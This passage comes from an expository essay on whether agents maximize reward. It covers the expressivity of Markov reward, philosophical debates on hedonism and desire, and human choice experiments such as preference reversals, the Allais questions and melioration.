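Memory also makes learning harder. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a learner that treated each one as a separate state would almost never see the same state twice.

Another fix keeps the state unchanged and uses several rewards, each with a minimum total. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this works for any set of acceptable policies, as long as none of them randomize. In the corridors, one reward could be +1 for keeping left in A and −1 for keeping left in B, and the other could be the opposite. If both totals must be at least zero after a round trip, only the two consistent policies are acceptable.

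### Goods that are hard to compare

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the completeness axiom because some goods may not be comparable. For example, it is unclear what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

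Suppose the engineer from earlier can't rank a distant job at $90,000 against staying near her father. If she were indifferent, a raise to $90,100 would make her prefer the job. If she still can't rank them after the raise, the original two options can't have had equal utility, even though neither was better.

She still has to sign the contract or not, and an observer can fit numbers to what she does. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann worked out how to do utility theory without completeness. A utility function can still respect every preference the agent has, but it will also rank pairs that she doesn't. Such a function can describe her choices, but this doesn't fully save Sutton's hypothesis, which was about everything we mean by goals. *Three Dogmas* concludes that researchers can go on using reward, but should know which goals it excludes and be open to other ways of expressing them.

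### Several objectives

Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum of objectives, which Silver and his co-authors propose, misses some good compromises. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, which score 10 for safety and 0 for speed, 0 for safety and 10 for speed, or 4 for each. If safety has a weight of w and speed has a weight of 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the third way never has the highest total. But a passenger who judges each ride by its lower score would choose it.

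Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single Markov reward ranks policies by how well they do on several other rewards, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express rules such as maximizing the lowest of the reward totals, or reaching a minimum total on one reward before maximizing another.

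A single number can still express the passenger's goal if the taxi's reward, given at the end of the ride, is the lower of the two scores. To work toward that reward, the taxi has to keep track of both scores during the ride, so this also relies on the memory repair. The repair doesn't work for two other kinds of goal because they violate the expected utility axioms themselves.

A single reward number cannot express absolute priority for one goal over another, because such a priority violates continuity. If a crash counts as much as a million hours of delay, a taxi maximizing that reward will accept an extra one-in-ten-million risk of a crash to save an hour. Someone who gives safety absolute priority would refuse every such trade, and no finite weight on crashes can express that. Few people seem to have such a priority in practice, since anyone who drives to the cinema accepts some risk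 of death for entertainment.

The other is a limit on an average, which can violate independence. The following example has the same structure as one by Bowling and colleagues. A taxi firm wants as much income as possible with an average of at most one complaint a day. Plan A earns $500 with one complaint, and plan B earns $1,000 with two, so the firm chooses A. Now suppose a coin flip each morning decides whether the taxi goes out. The averages fall to $250 and half a complaint for A, and $500 and one complaint for B, so the firm switches to B. A defender of the axiom can point out that once the coin has sent the taxi out, the firm would want to switch back to A if it applied its rule afresh. But the firm's goal makes sense if a regulator checks only the average.

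Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. That doesn't follow, because the reward for eating could increase with the time since the last meal if hunger is part of the state. They grant that an AI system trained on one reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with many drives, but they think it more practical to build the objectives in separately.

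### Risk

Silver and his co-authors also hold that a single reward can represent attitudes to risk. Suppose a gambler's utility is the square root of her total winnings, and she can choose between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10. If she has won nothing, the sure $4 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an average utility of about 1.58, so she takes the $4. If she has already won $100, the utilities are about 10.20 and 10.24, so she gambles. Her best choice depends on her past winnings, which a Markov reward can't reflect unless the state includes them.

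In practice, the discount factor γ is almost always at least 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that in this case, if two Markov rewards rank every possible course of events the same way, their returns differ only in zero point and unit. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's.

If the state includes the gambler's winnings, the reward for each step can be the increase in the square root of those winnings, so a single reward can express the gambler's aversion to risk. Silver and his co-authors are right in that sense. Adding memory to the state doesn't let a reward express attitudes to risk that violate the independence axiom, such as the pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

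### Describing an agent and giving it a task

An observer describing an agent only has to account for the policy it follows. Skalse and Abate point out that if the agent always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best one. For example, the reward can be 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other. The corridor example therefore can't show that any particular robot fails to maximize a Markov reward. If the robot always keeps left, a reward for keeping left fits, even if its designer would have accepted other behavior too.

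Training often fails to find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly, which the corridor rewards fail to do.

The corridor problem is evidence about the robot only if the robot's behavior depends on the past. Suppose it usually keeps left in B, but keeps right there after someone makes it keep right in A. This is evidence against a reward that depends only on corridor and side, but not against one that also depends on the robot's earlier moves. An engineer who is unmoved by the extra $100, or a taxi that refuses every trade between safety and speed, would be evidence against any utility function, even one with memory, because none can exactly represent such preferences.

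Other failures matter only to designers. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point. A reward can express this in any one environment, because someone can list the states from which return is possible, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate, but not for an observer who can see where it is. Vamplew and colleagues want a self-driving car to keep separate scores for travel time, energy and harm so that people can review its trade-offs and change them. That would be a good reason to avoid a single reward even if one fit the car's behavior perfectly.

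Alternatives to Markov reward have limits too. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify an objective. They suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimize in general. Among the more practical ones, reward machines and long-run average reward can each express tasks that the other can't.

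## Philosophical arguments about whether people act for reward

A reward number can describe a person's choices even if that number is not what she wants. Philosophers have debated a similar claim about pleasure for centuries, and parts of that debate also apply to reward.

### Psychological hedonism and Butler's reply

Psychological hedonism is the theory that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and want everything else as a means to these. A psychological hedonist would say that an engineer who turned down a better-paid job to stay near her father wanted his company for the enjoyment it brought her.

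Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made the best-known reply in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that eating gives us pleasure, while swallowing a stone doesn't, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from getting something we already wanted, so we must have wanted the food itself.

Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Suppose a retired man takes up chess to enjoy himself. He won't enjoy winning unless he wants to win, so he lets himself start to care about it. Butler is right that this desire comes before the pleasure of winning, but the man has it only because he wanted pleasure. In addition, some pleasures, such as the smell of a neighbor's lilac, need no prior desire.

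Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two possible answers to Sober but argues that Butler's point still blocks a persuasive inference to hedonism. People notice that they feel pleasure when they get what they want, and conclude that they wanted the pleasure. That conclusion doesn't follow if the pleasure comes from satisfying a desire for something else.

Hedonists can explain any sacrifice as a pursuit of pleasure, even if the only pleasure is the half second a dying soldier spends enjoying his own heroism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the fact that they can always give such an explanation doesn't make it more plausible than rival explanations.

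A better test separates the facts from the person's beliefs about them. Suppose the engineer can either arrange excellent care for her father but believe that he is suffering, or leave him to suffer but believe that he is fine. Either way, she will forget having chosen. If she wants only her own pleasure, she should let him suffer. If she arranges the care, a hedonist could say she does so because the thought of abandoning him is unbearable at the moment of choice. But she would be accepting years of worry for a minute of relief. The hedonist could then still claim that she acts for pleasure, but not that she maximizes it over time.

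### When reward is a learning signal

Butler's premise fails if reward means a learning signal. A baby tasting sugar for the first time doesn't need to want it already for the taste to produce the signal. The signal then strengthens whatever she just did, and a desire for sweet things follows.

Butler's conclusion may still be true. The process makes the baby want sweet things without requiring her to want the signal, which she has probably never noticed. It would take a further argument to show that a desire produced by a signal is a desire for that signal.

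Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, defends a view closer to hedonism. When someone imagines an outcome, brain networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents the outcome. To desire the outcome is to have pleasure as part of that representation. The pleasure can even be unconscious, as with the gut's signals to the brain about sugar and fat. This reverses Butler's order of explanation. But Carruthers also holds that pleasure carries information about what is good for the organism. If so, the engineer's pleasure at the thought of an evening with her father may be how she judges the evening, rather than a further thing she hopes to get from it.

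### Reasons and histories

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson distinguished the reason for which someone acts from other reasons she has. He defined a reason as a desire, in a broad sense that includes whims and a sense of duty, together with a belief that the action will serve it. An engineer offered a job in another city may want to see her father and also dislike the other city's climate. Either would justify refusing the job. According to Davidson, if she refused for her father's sake, that is true because her desire to see him caused the refusal.

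Years of pleasant evenings with him also helped cause her refusal, by giving her the desire behind it. They aren't her reason for refusing, because nobody refuses a job in order to have had pleasant evenings in the past. Reward would be her goal only if the refusal were caused by a desire for future reward and a belief that refusing would bring it. She may be unaware of such a cause, since people can be wrong about which of their desires led them to act. Her sincere denial is therefore some evidence that reward wasn't her goal, but it isn't conclusive.

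Davidson later pointed out that acting for a reason takes more than a desire that causes the action. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason. The desire has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is. So even if a scanner found a signal of expected reward in the engineer's brain just before she refused, and the signal contributed to her refusal, that would not show that she refused for the sake of reward.

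### Commitment

The economist Amartya Sen argues in "Rational Fools" (1977) that people sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for them. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, you have sympathy, and you will feel better if you help to stop it. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment.

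In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, because that is the one he got. The reply would be fair if the first boy had wanted the other to have the large apple. His annoyance suggests that he wanted it himself and would have taken the small one out of politeness.

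Defenders of maximization answer that a commitment is one more preference. The boy prefers a large apple to a small one, but he prefers taking the small one to being rude. A utility function can represent both preferences if outcomes include who chose. This answer works for as-if maximization, as long as its defender says in advance which features of a choice may count. But as Sen emphasized, if preferences include commitments, we can no longer infer from someone's choice that it made her better off.

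Sen later described an airplane passenger who lowers his window shade because his neighbor wants to play a computer game. The passenger would rather have the sun, and he thinks the game is a waste of his neighbor's time. Sen thinks the passenger is making room for someone else's goal without adopting it. The philosopher Philip Pettit finds this hard to understand, because the passenger must at least want to let his neighbor decide. If the passenger lowers the shade just because one does such things when asked, he is following a rule, like an engineer who never considers jobs in other cities, and not computing which choice maximizes reward.

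### Desire as a state of the reward system

Some philosophers think reward is part of what a desire is, rather than the thing desired. A common view is that desiring something means being disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected to this view by describing a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. The man is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on.

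Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in *In Praise of Desire* (2014) that to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward. The brain does this when representing the thing as present contributes to a signal that drives learning. One of their examples is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile or something it indicates, such as her approval. If he desires her approval, the approval is the reward, and the signal makes his attitude toward it a desire. The theory therefore connects every such desire to reinforcement learning without implying that anyone wants the signal.

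In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) accepts the general approach but argues that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state of the reward system. The system tracks expected and received reward and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that tracks received reward. Pober gives two examples that make this look odd. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a candy bar he loved as a child, but he finds it too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the candy.

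Arpaly and Schroeder can say that Marge always wanted a certain kind of taste and didn't know that frog legs had it. Pober grants this and relies more on an argument about timing. Desires move people to get things, so they have to be active before people have those things. The received side responds to the candy only once Homer has it, while the expected side is already active as he unwraps it. Pober concludes that to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding.

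One could reply that the calculation of received reward moves Homer indirectly, by teaching his reward system what to expect. But then the state that gets him to unwrap the candy isn't a desire, which is a strange result for a theory meant to identify the brain state that does what desires do. The difference between the theories also affects how we judge people with addictions, whose reward systems overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the extra motivation as separate from the person's desire, and so as a reason to blame her less. Pober treats it as part of the desire, so this excuse fails. Both theories need the brain's dopamine system, or something like it, to compute expected and received reward.

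### A signal that teaches and a goal worth having

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, presented at a symposium in May, de Font-Reaulx (2026) posed a puzzle about what reward could be in a person. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward is a number that teaches the agent and that the agent tries to maximize. To teach people, reward should be something simple that an innate mechanism can produce. But to be what people ultimately aim at, it should be rich enough to cover the things they seem to aim at, such as truth, fairness and their children's happiness.

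On one view, reward consists of innate signals from things such as food, sex and injury. This fits reward's role in teaching people what to do. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) traces the rewarding effect of food and drink to signals that arise inside the body after swallowing and reflect energy, nutrients and hydration. But if people aim only at such signals, a scientist who loves truth pursues it only as an indirect way of getting them.

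Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, explains how people can come to care about things that played no part in human evolution. A child innately responds to companionship and displays of athletic skill. He watches football with his father and friends and becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, after which the team's fortunes themselves produce reward signals. This makes the view that people act for reward less crude, but it doesn't remove the strongest objection, which is that if the signal is the target, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it. De Font-Reaulx notes that we regard behavior of this kind, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and that we can resist it when we think about it.

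A second answer is that reward comes from goals people acquire. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), turn the idea of reward as progress toward a target into a formula:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose a hiker is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, and we measure distance in a straight line. She starts √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, from her goal. A unit of water brings her to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, for a reward of 0.93. A unit of food would give a reward of only 0.16. Once she has had all the water she needs, another unit moves her away from the goal, so its reward is negative. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that goals such as financial stability or becoming a lawyer work in the same way. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, cite evidence that people can immediately treat a new, otherwise neutral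 outcome as a reward, and learn from it, if it fits their current goal.

The difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they expect, and reward is progress toward a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit this and say they don't know how people set goals. They suggest that some goals are means to basic needs and that others come from friends or advertising. Copying a friend's ambition would avoid the circularity, but then reward doesn't explain why the person has that ambition.

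De Font-Reaulx prefers a third answer, that reward signals are evidence about what people aim at. We use light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the object, not the light. Similarly, the mind uses reward signals to update its estimate of a further quantity, *basic value*, which it tries to maximize. Other information can change the estimate too. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before taking a bite. A signal from a button in the brain would be like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

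The mathematics of learning barely changes. The temporal-difference rule still reaches the correct long-run values if the signal matches the basic value of each step on average, at least in simple environments where the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. The rule fails if the signal is systematically wrong, as in De Font-Reaulx's example of an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar.

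De Font-Reaulx answers the obvious objection that basic value is mysterious by saying that it is whatever quantity the mind represents and uses to regulate motivation. This quantity need not exist outside the mind. For example, if a man devoted his life to maximizing holiness, we could explain everything he did even if nothing were holy.

This reply leaves a harder problem. If reward signals were the mind's only evidence about basic value, and it always took them at face value, an agent estimating basic value would behave exactly like one predicting reward. The two differ only if the agent can recognize some signals as misleading, which requires assumptions about what the signals are supposed to indicate. De Font-Reaulx has to explain where those assumptions come from, and suggests in *The Pursuit of Value* that evolution has tuned our minds to interpret the signals in ways that steer us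 toward what is good for us. That could explain why we distrust a button in the brain, but it again relies on some of the innate machinery in the first answer.

### Values in how a person divides up the options

All three answers treat what a person values as a quantity attached to outcomes. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's values lie partly in how they divide up the possibilities before evaluating them. In the paper's example, Masha grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks or feels that mixing meat and dairy matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", so she chooses different lunches than she otherwise would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she still holds some of her old values in the questions she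 asks.

Aronowitz argues that these divisions have many sources besides what a person finds or once found rewarding. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. But this evidence also suggests an objection, because French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction. If a language can give people a division that doesn't reflect what they value, Masha's question might also be just a habit.

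Aronowitz has identified a problem for anyone who wants to test whether people maximize. Suppose Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters much more to birds. He picks the best option given how he has divided them, but ends up with a worse window for birds than he could have had. Whether his choice counts as maximizing depends on whether we describe the options as he does or as the store does.

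### The experience machine and brain stimulation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank and believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experiences mattered to us, we should all plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

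The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to plug in partly because they like to keep the life they have. In a study published in 2010, he told students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay, compared with 46 percent when told nothing about their real lives and 50 percent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. By contrast, when Dan Weijers put Nozick's original question to students, 84 percent declined to plug in.

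If contact with reality were decisive, far more people should have chosen to leave the machine. But the results don't support hedonism either. Someone who cared only about pleasure would have little reason to prefer her present life to a millionaire's life in Monaco, unless she doubted that she would enjoy it. Many people seem to be attached to the particular life they know, rather than to pleasure or reality as such.

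The machine is also an imperfect test of whether people's goal is reward, because pleasure and reward can differ. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin) points out that life in the machine may not be highly rewarding if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward. Direct brain stimulation is closer to wireheading, which means obtaining the reward signal without the things that normally produce it.

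There are a few human cases of compulsive electrical self-stimulation of the brain. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

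She clearly gave up other things for the stimulation, as we would expect if reward were her goal. But if the stimulation reinforced whatever she did just before it, she would also have turned the dial more and more, whether or not she was aiming at the stimulation. Her pleas to her family also show that she cared about other things. The evidence would be stronger if people who had never felt the stimulation, but understood what it would do, were willing to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

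## Choice experiments with people

Experimenters usually test as-if maximization in people on the assumption that utility depends only on amounts of money and their probabilities.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One pair was:

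- Safer bet: a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- Long shot: a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that people choose mainly by the chance of winning but set prices mainly by the amount they could win. If so, many people would choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one.

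In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between imaginary bets of this kind. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73 percent) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83 percent never showed it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen a safer bet over a long shot three times, with real money at stake. His final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safer bet. If each price is the amount he finds exactly as good as the bet, the long shot must have a higher utility, because 550 points are better than 400. But his choices imply that the safer bet has a higher utility. Someone could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safer bet, and then buying the safer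 bet from him for 400. He would again have neither bet, and 150 fewer points than when he started.

He was one of 14 students who took part individually. They heard a long explanation of why honest prices were in their interest and saw their earlier answers before giving final ones. Six of the 14 reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. When an experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to these 11, six readily changed an answer, three did so only after hearing how they could lose points in a circle of trades, and two refused.

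Carelessness might explain the reversals. Suppose a proportion p of true preferences are for the safer bet, and people sometimes slip when choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that the first experiment's results would require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. Their calculation relies on the doubtful assumption that slips are equally likely whichever bet someone prefers. A careless price for the long shot can be far too high, while few people would ask much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both noisy choice and the way people have to give their answers.

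In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversal had no relevance to economics. They tested a long list of possible flaws, including students' distrust of psychologists, but the effect persisted. People who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time without real payoffs and 70 percent of the time with them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

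Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman narrowed down the cause in 1990 by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved choices that went in a circle. In most of the others, people had priced the long shot higher than a sum of cash they would choose over it. A defender of maximization can therefore keep a single ranking for most people's choices by refusing to count their prices as evidence. That is a concession, because economists often use stated prices to measure utility.

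### The Allais choices

The two questions that Allais proposed in 1953 have prizes in francs:

| Question | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 million for certain |
| 1 | B | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | C | 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing |
| 2 | D | 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose A and D. Since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, we can give winning nothing a utility of 0. Choosing A over B then means that

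u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100)

No expected utility function fits a preference for A over B together with a preference for D over C. A and B share an 89 percent chance of 100 million, and replacing this shared part with nothing turns A into C and B into D. Under the independence axiom, that replacement should not change which gamble a person prefers. The answers are still compatible with a weaker kind of maximization, in which a person ranks gambles consistently but not by their average utility.

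Allais meant his questions as an argument about what a reasonable person may prefer. According to Mongin (2019), decision theorists began to treat them as an empirical refutation of expected utility in the late 1970s. The empirical record is mixed. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, reanalyzes 83 experiments with 9,152 pairs of answers. The experiments below come from that collection. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller ran the first three, John Conlisk the next two, and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues the last.

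| People and prizes | Number of people | Fit expected utility | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch public, imaginary millions | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch public, real prizes up to $28 | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Students, real prizes up to $28 | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Students, imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Students, imaginary millions, gambles described in stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
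| Students, real prizes up to $23, different probabilities | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Someone who flipped a coin for each question would fit expected utility half the time, so 50 percent is a poor score. Coin flips would also produce A and D as often as B and C. Random slips by people who maximize expected utility would do the same if slips are likelier when two options are closer in utility, because the utility gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Such slips can't explain why A and D is much more common than B and C when the prizes are hypothetical and in the millions.

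Conlisk ran two experiments with the same prizes and overall probabilities, but in one of them people read about each gamble in stages. The share choosing A and D was 44 percent without the stages and 11 percent with them. This difference is especially hard to reconcile with expected utility, because a utility function that depends only on prizes and probabilities can't account for it.

In the last experiment, the version of option B had a 20 percent chance of the top prize and a 25 percent chance of nothing. Most people violated expected utility in the opposite direction from the one Allais described. Blavatskyy and colleagues rightly call Allais's pattern fragile, but expected utility described people's choices even less well here than it did with imaginary millions.

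### Choosing the better option and earning less

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons pecking at two keys for food divided their pecks in proportion to the food each key had yielded. A key that provided two-thirds of the food got about two-thirds of the pecks. This *matching law* doesn't refute maximization, because matching earned close to the most food possible in Herrnstein's setup, where food became available at irregular times and stayed available until the pigeon collected it.

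Herrnstein later explained matching by *melioration*, a tendency to shift toward whichever option currently gives more reward per try. A meliorating animal ignores how its choices affect later rewards. To distinguish melioration from maximization, experimenters built tasks in which choosing the option that currently gives more reduces future rewards.

For example, suppose a person repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and n is how many of her last ten presses were on the left. The left button pays 12 − n cents and the right button pays 10 − n. The left button always pays 2 cents more, but each press on it lowers the next ten payments by a cent each. Someone who always presses left ends up earning 2 cents a press, and someone who always presses right earns 10.

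In *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (1993), Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues had volunteers work for money in six procedures. Every choice earned a payment, but its size or speed depended on the person's recent choices. People often earned well below the maximum because they favored the option that was better at the moment. Pigeons made the same error in a 1981 experiment by William Vaughan, drifting toward a division of their time that gave them less food overall.

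These experiments test a more specific claim than as-if maximization, because the experimenter sets the reward and knows the highest possible total. Someone who always presses left still maximizes her next payment. She would also maximize her return if her discount factor were below about 0.67 per press, since the 2 extra cents would then outweigh the ten later losses. But it is hard to believe anyone discounts money by a third every few seconds.

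A better explanation is that many people don't notice how their choices affect later pay. Todd Gureckis and Bradley Love found in 2009 that people earned more in a task like this when the screen showed a cue about the task's current state, which would be n in the example. People who failed without the cue didn't maximize their pay, but they may have been trying to while misunderstanding how the task worked.

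### Consistency across many budgets

The strongest evidence for maximization comes from experiments that let people spend a budget many times at different prices. Researchers then use Afriat's theorem to check whether one utility function fits all the purchases. Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran such a test online with 1,182 Dutch adults (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2013). In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at new prices. The computer would pay out only one account, chosen with equal odds, so putting more points in the cheaper account meant a larger total but more risk. At the end, participants received €0.25 per point for one round chosen at random.

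Choi and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 1, with lower scores for people whose choices stop being contradictory only if an observer allows for more waste. The buyer of apples and pears discussed earlier, whose choices fit a utility function only if she may waste a fifth of her money, would score 0.8. The Dutch adults averaged 0.881, or about 12 percent waste. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 rounds, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

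The score was 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger ones, 3.3 points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, and 2.6 points lower for less educated people. In an analysis of 517 households that adjusted for income, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth. This suggests that the score measures more than skill at an unusual computer task, though it doesn't prove that inconsistent choices make people poorer.

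People can score high while making bad decisions. Someone who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, although this often means buying the more expensive account when the cheaper one is just as likely to pay out. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every decision, with the two accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. Someone who always puts equal points in both accounts passes even this stricter test. She may be extremely averse to risk, or she may be following a rule to avoid thinking about prices. The score is therefore evidence that people choose as if they were maximizing, but it is little evidence of whether they compute values.

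### Whether people stand by their violations

If people regard their violations as mistakes, they may have a consistent ranking and fail to express it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students. They first offered participants rules that would make some choices for them. The transitivity rule, for example, would choose A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. About 85 percent of people accepted each of six standard rules, while about 10 percent accepted rules that did the opposite.

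People then chose between gambles. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43 percent violated it at least once, and of those who had accepted independence, 75 percent violated it. Accepting a rule did not make people less likely to break it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent.

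Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed these data one rule at a time. They tested whether people revised their choices more often to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite. If not, the revisions might only show that people will resolve a conflict when an experimenter points it out. The difference was clear for transitivity and for the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice, but not for independence. In a separate online study of independence by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people revised their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite at the same rate.

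Bayle and colleagues could have missed a modest difference because so few people accepted the opposite rules in the original experiment. They also ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option, and found the original pattern again, with smaller effects. Many people apparently want their choices to follow one ranking, and some will correct their choices when shown that they don't follow one. There is much less reason to think that people want to rank gambles by average utility, as independence requires.

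### Distorted inputs

Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, published in 1979 and revised in 1992, keeps the idea of maximization but changes what people maximize. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and replace each probability p with a weight w(p). In the 1992 version, someone can choose both A and D in Allais's questions only if

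1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

The theory can accommodate this pattern only if the last percentage point before certainty carries more weight than the one between 10 and 11 percent. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their own data, the two weights are about 0.088 and 0.009, so the theory easily meets this condition.

Prospect theory can be refuted if its curve is fixed in advance. With the same curve, nobody should have chosen B and C in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, but 56 percent of people did. The curve gives a weight of 0.43 to the last 25 percentage points before certainty and only 0.13 to those between 20 and 45 percent, so any violations should take Allais's form. Another problem, reported by Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), is that the Allais choices seem to come from a dislike of receiving nothing rather than from a special attraction to certainty.

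The theory still describes many choices well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the questions from the 1979 paper, using imaginary money, with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They found the original pattern for 94 percent of the questions, though it was often weaker. Preference reversals are harder to explain with the theory, because the same values and weights should determine both choices and prices. Some later versions let the reference point move when a person owns a bet, which can produce reversals but also makes the theory harder to refute.

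### Limited computation

*Resource rationality* is the view that people make the best use of limited time, attention and memory. Similarly, Lichtenstein and Slovic raised the possibility that starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward is an efficient way to price a bet when few people are trying to exploit the method. Glimcher (2022) discusses the related idea that neural codes carry as much information as possible for each signal a neuron sends.

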